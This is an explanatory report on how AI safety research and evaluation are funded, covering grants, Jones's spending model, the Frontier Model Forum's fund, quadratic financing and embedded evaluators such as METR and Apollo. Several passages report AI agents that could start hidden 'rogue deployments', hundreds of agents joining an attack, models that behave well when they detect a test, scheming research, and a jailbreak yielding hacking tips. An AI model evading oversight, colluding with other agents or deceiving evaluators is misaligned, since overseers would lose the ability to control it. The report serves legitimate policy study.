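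The Alignment Project offers credits for developers' APIs, which let a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. With these credits, a researcher can ask a finished model a hundred thousand questions, but generally cannot inspect its internal numbers, see its training data, read other users' conversations or test it before release. Researchers can do some of this work on models whose developers have published the internal numbers, but they cannot use those models to learn how a particular commercial product affects its users.

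Developers can be generous with the more limited kind of access. The Treasury's October 2026 plan includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, supported by £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value and show outsiders little about how its systems work, so promising them is not evidence that the developer would give outsiders internal access.

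Speed is the hardest thing to get from a grant. The Alignment Project took about half a year from its announcement to its first awards, and developers may replace a model in that time. The institute's own staff can work much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave them access to Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public for fear that people could use it to attack computer networks. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A permanent public team is a better use of money than a round of grants for testing new models. Work that should outlast any particular model, such as the mathematical theory in the table, suits universities well enough.

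### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate what society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. If AI is at least as dangerous, Jones argues, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

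American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). The benefit counts only if the money actually reduces the danger, so Jones builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. They face one chance of extinction, at the end of a period of about ten years. They should go on spending until another dollar would do them as much good in the shops as it would in reducing the risk. At that point

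*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending is *η*. If *η* is 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. Jones uses cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v* ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). The right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

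This first estimate treats *η* and *δ* as fixed, although both change as spending rises. Jones's full model therefore specifies how the risk falls:

*δ* = *δ*₀(1 − *φ*) + *δ*₀*φe*^(−*ax*)

The risk of extinction with no spending is *δ*₀, and *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove. Spending, *x*, is a share of the period's income, and *a* sets how effective it is. In the main case, *δ*₀ is 1% and *φ* is one half. Jones sets *a* at about 6.9, so that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction.

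Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

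The main case gives no weight to people not yet born, so the large figures do not depend on concern for distant generations. The initial risk Jones assumes is also lower than many experts' estimates. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

The figures in the table are all large, but each comes from changing only one assumption. When Jones drew 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with initial risks between 0% and 2%, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the combinations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Jones tests for this by multiplying the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the main case) by the number of years (10) and by what people would pay to remove all of the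 removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the result is below 1, it is best to spend nothing. The result is 3 in the main case, but it would be 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The weakest of these inputs is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. In Jones's range, spending a year's GDP would eliminate anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, which reflects a lack of evidence. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer at Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

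Even so, actual spending is very low by comparison. The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so 1% of GDP is £30 billion, which is 500 times the institute's planned £60 million. But Jones's total covers everything that lowers the risk, including developers' own spending and perhaps defences against engineered diseases, so the institute's budget is only part of what should be compared with it.

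It would also be hard to spend £30 billion a year on safety research. That sum is about twice DSIT's planned yearly budget for all research. If the Alignment Project had given the maximum of £1 million to all 800 or so applicants, including the weak ones, it would have spent about £800 million, less than 0.03% of GDP. Jones's model gives good reason to think that societies spend too little on reducing the risk. But a minister deciding whether to give the institute another £20 million would learn more from the quality of the next few dozen applications than from a percentage of GDP.

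### Access by permission

The institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so this work depends on developers' goodwill. Its staff recently broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. Developers have some reason to agree to such tests, because the institute shares its findings with them and they can try to fix the faults before criminals discover them. But a developer that expected a damaging result could withhold its model.

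Governments can also limit the institute's access to new models. In September 2026 Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Five months earlier, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States with access to the original Mythos.

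In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, but Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

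Inspect and most of the alignment grants are much less exposed to this problem. If every developer stopped cooperating, researchers could still run Inspect on any model they could download or pay to use, and the mathematicians could continue their work.

### Changes of government

Public money also depends on politics. The institute has survived the fall of the government that created it, a change of name and the abolition of its department. In the reorganisation of July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). The promise of £120 million came three months later, so recent political change has favoured the institute.

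DSIT described its four-year budgets as a guide and reserved the right to move money away from work that was not delivering what it expected. Shared research could lose funding this way, because software needs maintenance every year and a long mathematical project may have no results to show a minister for several years. A grant that commits the money for the whole project protects researchers better than a yearly budget.

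### Research that every country can use

Safety research is a public good among countries as well as companies. Anyone abroad can download Inspect, and if a British grant helps prevent a catastrophe, most of the people saved will live outside the UK. Jones's model omits this spillover between countries, because the people who pay for safety in the model also receive the whole benefit.

Jones's test can be adapted to a country that acts alone and counts only the benefit to its own citizens. Suppose that the main case describes the whole world and that the country has 3% of the world's income. When it spends a given share of its income, it buys only 3% as much safety as the world would by spending the same share. The result of the test falls from 3 to 0.09, and the country's best spending falls to zero. A country acting alone would need more than a third of the world's income for any spending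 to be worthwhile. Countries therefore have the same reason to free-ride as developers that could share the cost of a test.

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends much less than Britain on the equivalent body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute's £60 million (about $80 million) comes from an economy roughly a tenth the size. A bill in Congress would raise the American figure to $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. Free-riding may explain part of the difference, but so may ordinary budget politics, and the President's science adviser supports giving the center more.

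Britain pays more than the simple calculation would predict, partly because it gets benefits that other countries do not. The institute works with the national security agencies, and its expertise gives Britain influence over technical standards that the country would otherwise have to accept from others. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said that no single country could deal with these challenges alone and promised the institute a significant part in shaping those standards.

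The same motives affect what a government chooses to fund. The main AI security measures in the Treasury's October plan came to £415 million, including £120 million for the institute. Most of the rest was for defending Britain against biological threats and cyberattacks. Some of that work will also help other countries, but a finance minister can justify it to voters by its benefits to Britain alone. Research that mostly benefits other countries is harder to justify, so it is more likely to need money from several governments.

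## Joint industry funding through the AI Safety Fund

Developers can also pool money for research that none of them would pay for alone. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The fund has paid for tests that every developer needs, but it has stayed very small and has mostly chosen subjects that are unlikely to drive away its backers' customers.

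### What the fund has paid for

The four companies and several donors promised over $10 million to the fund in a joint announcement, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation (which had not yet formally committed its share), former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The companies did not disclose how much of the money was theirs. They said the fund would help them keep a promise to the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems.

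The Meridian Institute, another non-profit organisation, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. It invited the first recipients to take part, and it paid only for research on models that developers had already released, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum's board has six members, all of them employees of the companies that belong to it. (Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.)

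The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients and the second gave over $5.2 million to 11, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). One early result was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote to test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. It has 322 questions, some with photographs from real laboratories, and SecureBio has made it available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academics. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 questions on bacterial threats.

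The second-round recipients came from more than 100 applicants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project at Apollo Research to detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model, and one at Morgan State University to compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI are studying systems of several AI agents. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers from developers on that subject, so the fund has supported at least some work that its backers were neglecting.

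Most of these projects are well suited to joint funding. Every developer needs to know whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and they can all use the same good set of questions to find out. Joint funding also suits a study that the Frontier Model Forum is paying for with Sentinel Bio, a charity that works to prevent pandemics. The study compares beginners who use an AI model to help them carry out a laboratory procedure with beginners who have only the internet. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* calls it one of the most comprehensive studies of its kind, which suggests that it was expensive, and few people would change chatbots because of the result.

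### The size of the fund

The Frontier Model Forum gave the fund's size as $12 million in its annual report, so less than $3 million remained after the two rounds, before subtracting running costs. In 2023 the companies said they expected more partners to contribute, but the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page now describes only plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to research.

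Outsiders don't know how much the Forum's members spend on their own safety research, but the fund's $12 million is a trivial sum for them. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary on cooperation between AI companies. That was an investment gain, not spending, but it is 1,400 times the size of the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) to the British Alignment Project, more than half of what all the backers of the joint fund contributed to it.

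In its 2025 report, the Forum still named only its four founders as the fund's industry supporters. Amazon and Meta, which are not founders, can use the virology test as freely as the companies that helped pay for it. This is what one would expect from the economics, but it is weak evidence of free-riding because the two companies may contribute in other ways, for example to the Forum's own budget of about $3 million a year.

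### Why each developer wants the others to pay

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $10 million to build and is worth $3 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $15 million, so the suite is worth building, but a developer that built it alone would lose $7 million. The next table shows what happens when different numbers of developers split the cost and everyone can use the suite.

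| Developers that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | (none) |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 10.00 | −7.00 | 3.00 |

The club can still fund the suite if one developer refuses to pay, because the other four still gain slightly more than they spend. If two refuse, the remaining three would lose money, so nobody builds the suite. Each developer's best outcome is to be the only one that refuses.

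The five could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless everybody does. A developer that refused would then lose a suite worth 3 to save 2. But once one developer had refused, the other four would do better to drop the contract and build the suite themselves, and a developer that expects this has good reason to refuse. They could instead deny the suite to anyone who didn't pay, but then the models of the developer that refused would go without the tests, and the public would be less safe.

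Even a club in which everyone pays will do too little, because it counts only the benefits to its members. Suppose that a more thorough suite would cost another 10 and be worth another 1 to each of the five developers and another 40 to the public. The developers would together gain only 5 from spending another 10, so they would choose the cheaper suite, and society would lose a net benefit of 35.

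### Quadratic financing

A government could add public money to whatever the developers pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests doing this through quadratic financing, a method of matching contributions that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl described in 2019. Developers choose which research projects to support, and the state tops up each project so that its total is

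*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the contributions. If five developers each pay 0.4, each square root is about 0.632. The five roots add up to about 3.16, and the square of that is 10. The developers have paid 2 and the state adds the other 8. If a single developer pays 2, the formula gives 2 and the state adds nothing. The method rewards projects that many contributors want.

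The formula also gives each developer more research for its money. When five developers contribute equally, a small extra payment from one raises the project's total by about five times as much. Suppose each developer gains 30 cents from every extra dollar of research. None would pay a dollar to gain 30 cents, but if that dollar brings five dollars of research, the developer gains $1.50. Together, the five developers also gain $1.50 from each dollar of research, so each decides as if it were counting the benefits to all five.

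The test suite then becomes much easier to fund. A developer can save only 0.4 by refusing to contribute, compared with 2 in the ordinary club. If three of the five refused, the other two could still fund the suite with 2.5 each, because the state would add 5.

The method's main weakness is collusion. Suppose each of the five developers proposes a project useful only to itself, and they all agree to put 0.4 each into every project. Each developer pays 2 and gets 10 for its own project, and the state pays 40 for research that isn't a public good. One developer could get the same result by fraud if it paid in 2 through five companies it secretly controlled. Trout says the method would need protection against both. Such protection would be hard to provide in an industry with only a handful of leading developers, whose staff already meet at the Forum. Trout also acknowledges that the method needs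 more testing in practice.

The formula by itself counts only the benefits to contributors. In Trout's plan, developers would also pay the government a compulsory insurance fee that rises with the risk of catastrophe, so research that protects the public would save them money. But developers would still pick the projects, so a project that none of them wants would get no contributions and therefore no funding under the formula.

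### Whether one company's accident hurts them all

Some people think that developers have a stronger reason to cooperate than the free-riding example suggests. A developer can win customers by showing that its chatbot does a task that a rival's can't. It is much harder to show that its product is less likely to fail dangerously, because dangerous failures are rare. If one developer's agent wipes a client's records, other businesses may decide not to use agents from any developer. A developer then benefits when its competitors become safer, and has a reason to tell them how.

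This argument is a better explanation of why developers would share safety methods than of why they would pay to discover them. A developer that already has a method of preventing accidents loses almost nothing by giving it away, and may gain from a more stable market. But each developer would rather have the others pay to discover the method.

The argument also depends on customers being unable to tell which products are safe. But Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so each developer already has a strong reason to correct its own models. If he is right, safety is a selling point and developers have a reason to keep their best methods secret. He is probably right about faults that customers see every day, such as a model refusing harmless requests, but few customers could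 judge whether a model would help a terrorist.

Developers do share some safety information. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to exchange information about ways around their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. That summer Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, including unflattering ones. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

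The exercise shows that rivals can find and publish each other's faults without a law or a grant. It was also cheap and covered only models already on sale. Each company knew the other would publish results about its models too, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

The Hugging Face attack is a better test of the argument because the agents were OpenAI's but the alarm spread to the whole industry. Two months later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. This is roughly how companies with a shared reputation would be expected to act, although they may also want to write the rules before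 a government does. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta stays out, it could still benefit from any public confidence the new body creates.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that harm competition, and developers sometimes cite it as a reason to be cautious about working together. The main antitrust statute in the United States is the Sherman Act. Courts treat an agreement made only to limit output as illegal whatever the motive, but they weigh the benefits of a legitimate joint project between rivals against the damage to competition.

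*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, says it is much safer legally for companies to promise joint investment in safety research, while each sets its own development timetable, than to promise to slow development together. A separate statute also gives joint research partial protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly reports that competition officials seem to accept joint testing and exchanges of information about threats, but that agreements on release dates, training spending or the pace of development are more likely to cause legal trouble.

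Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether AI companies need more protection from antitrust law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with concerns. None had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

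Developers do face some uncertainty about antitrust law. American officials withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. Two senators have proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over AI. The proposal is now part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But a fund that pays a biosecurity organisation to write virology questions bears very little resemblance to a cartel, so antitrust law does little to explain why the AI Safety Fund is so small.

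### Why a club is unlikely to fund conflicting work

None of the 11 projects in the fund's second round appears to study how a popular chatbot affects its ordinary users. This is consistent with the Forum's purpose of reducing severe risks to public safety and security. But the Forum's members chose that purpose, and they would have good commercial reasons to avoid research on chatbots' effects on users even if their charter allowed it.

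Suppose all five developers sell a chatbot with the popular feature that may harm some users. The first developer to have its product studied and make the resulting changes would lose 50 in profit. A rival might happily pay for that study, but the developer could respond by paying for a study of the rival's product. People who have to work together on a board will usually prefer not to fund studies of each other's products.

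In one case a club could do better than its members could separately. If 47 of the lost 50 comes from customers who move to rivals that keep the feature, a developer loses only 3 when all five remove it at once. Each would gain 4 from having a safer product, lose 3, and pay 0.2 for its share of a study that costs 1, leaving it 0.8 ahead. But any developer that quietly kept the feature could take customers from the other four, so the agreement would need policing. It would also be an agreement between competitors about what they sell, which is much harder to defend under antitrust law than a shared test.

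Competitors can also agree to do less. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined car makers about $1 billion after they had worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases and then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI companies could face similar accusations if they agreed not to introduce safety measures. Members of an industry group may not even need such an agreement if they all know which studies the others would dislike.

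## Donor-funded evaluation by METR

Developers that share a board are unlikely to pay for awkward studies of one another's products. An outside body that takes none of their money has less reason to avoid such studies. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Donors pay for nearly all of its work, but it can't do much of that work unless developers give it access.

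### Who gains and who loses from an evaluation

Like the British institute's tests, METR's evaluations are work that does not pay and that conflicts with developers' profits. Most of the benefit goes to other developers, businesses and governments. After a bad result, the developer may have to postpone a launch or may lose customers.

The size of the conflict depends largely on what the evaluator may publish. In the invented example below, donors pay for an evaluation of a new model, so the evaluation costs the developer nothing. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

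| What the evaluator may publish | Developer's gain | Developer's expected lost profit | Developer's net result | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| A short summary | 4 | 3 | 1 | 25 |
| A full report | 4 | 12 | −8 | 60 |

Even a private report helps other people, because the developer will fix some of the faults. If the developer could choose the terms, it would allow no publication. An evaluator that can turn down the work can insist on publishing a summary, since the developer would still prefer that to no evaluation. But if the evaluator insists on publishing the full report, the developer will refuse the evaluation, and the public will get neither the summary nor the fixes.

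Independent money therefore improves the evaluator's position up to a point. An evaluator that depends on fees might have to accept the private report, while one with donors can insist on the summary. To get the full report, a law or public pressure would have to make the developer lose more than 8 by refusing.

### METR's money

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at the conference organisation TED. The other supporters METR lists include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

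METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC (2026). Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But money no longer seems to be METR's main constraint. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

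METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations given or directed by employees of the leading ones. Barnes was open to gifts from developers' employees in an earlier appeal for money (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*), provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule makes sense, because an employee who owns shares in a developer may be as keen as the company to avoid a bad evaluation result.

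The main exception is free use of the developers' models. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so its costs would rise if a developer withdrew free use. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR disclosed in one report that free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people working on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

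METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias. No policy could remove all ties between evaluators and AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will usually have crossed paths with the companies.

Part of each donation to METR subsidizes some of the richest companies in the world. When METR finds a fault in OpenAI's systems, OpenAI learns for free what it might otherwise have paid a consultant to find. METR could end the subsidy by charging a fee, but it would then have a financial reason to please the companies it evaluates.

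### What the developer still decides

A developer can limit an evaluation even when it doesn't fund it, most simply by giving the evaluator too little time. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test for the AI Safety Fund, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a new model called Astra. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work, and it then got four days. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

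The developer also decides how much the evaluator can see. Anyone with an ordinary account can question a model, but Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception need to examine the model's inner workings. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may give the same answers as a safe model.

METR has still published unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic asked it to review the section of a company risk report on AI systems that automate research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR publicly judged Anthropic's redactions to a different report, on the risk of sabotage by a model, after reading the unredacted text.

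Those reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access. They are weaker evidence that a developer would tolerate a finding that threatened a launch, since few customers leave because of a poor argument in a risk report.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's largest evaluation so far is the Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information, including how they used AI agents in their own work. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks in March. METR does not accept payment for assessments of this kind.

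METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, but expected such concealment to become harder to rule out within months. The Hugging Face attack came in July. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the project, does not give the terms on which the companies could redact it.

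The project's design probably made it easier for the developers to agree. Most outside evaluations take place just before a launch, when a bad result is most expensive and the evaluator has least time. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) instead proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results into public assessments of the industry. No product has to wait for such an assessment. A worrying finding about four developers at once also gives customers little reason to switch between them. However, an assessment of the whole industry may put less pressure on the worst developer.

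### Two investigations at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each had a researcher inside OpenAI as a trial of embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and people. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building.

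OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently tell readers what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future. In both this pilot and the Frontier Risk Report, METR found weaknesses in how developers monitor their own agents. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

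The rule about redactions affects how far readers can trust a reassuring summary. Suppose that 10 out of 100 evaluations find a serious fault, and that developers silently remove the fault from 8 of the 10 public summaries. Readers then see 98 reassuring summaries, 8 of which hide a serious fault. Reading a reassuring summary therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious fault only from 10% to about 8%. If the evaluators could say that a redaction had removed something important, readers would know which 8 summaries to distrust and could trust the other 90 much more.

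METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days in OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, since hundreds of agents had eventually joined the attack.

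In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that no other industry would call the report independent. The reader pointed out that OpenAI could redact what it disliked and, if METR displeased it, could refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models. The reader is right about OpenAI's power over METR but gives no evidence that OpenAI used it to change the findings. If OpenAI had done so, METR's statement about redactions would have been reckless to publish.

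### Anthropic's evaluators from Accenture

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators in the company. Anthropic soon announced that the first would come from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They were to have much the same access as employees, and would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

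That is broader access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, but the funding is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get more businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. Accenture could therefore lose a sales partnership as well as a fee if it wrote a damaging report. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from governments or a pooled fund.

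It is unclear how much the public will learn from the arrangement. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. CNBC reported in October that Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money to try "elements" of embedded evaluation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic's example. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it.

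OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said they had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied punishing them for raising safety concerns.

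The researchers thought these reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, but that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access. These accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which adds that METR declined to comment.

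In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company's account, but he accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it may have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

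Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals may have damaged evaluation, because embedded evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. An employee who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal has good reason to avoid all such conversations.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research group) and Goodfire (which specialises in how models work internally). OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce take no payment but may accept free computing or free use of the models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

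Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of the four public agreements. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. They can see relevant code, training data and records, and question versions of a model from different stages of its training. OpenAI limits this access to models, periods and questions agreed with Apollo. It may withhold information if sharing it would be technically impractical, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unfavourable.

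The rules on talking to employees are tighter. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If any other employee raises confidential information relevant to the research, Apollo must end the conversation and go through OpenAI, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. This gives employees a clear rule, which the dismissed researchers had asked for, but it would stop a worried employee from going straight to the evaluator.

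Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

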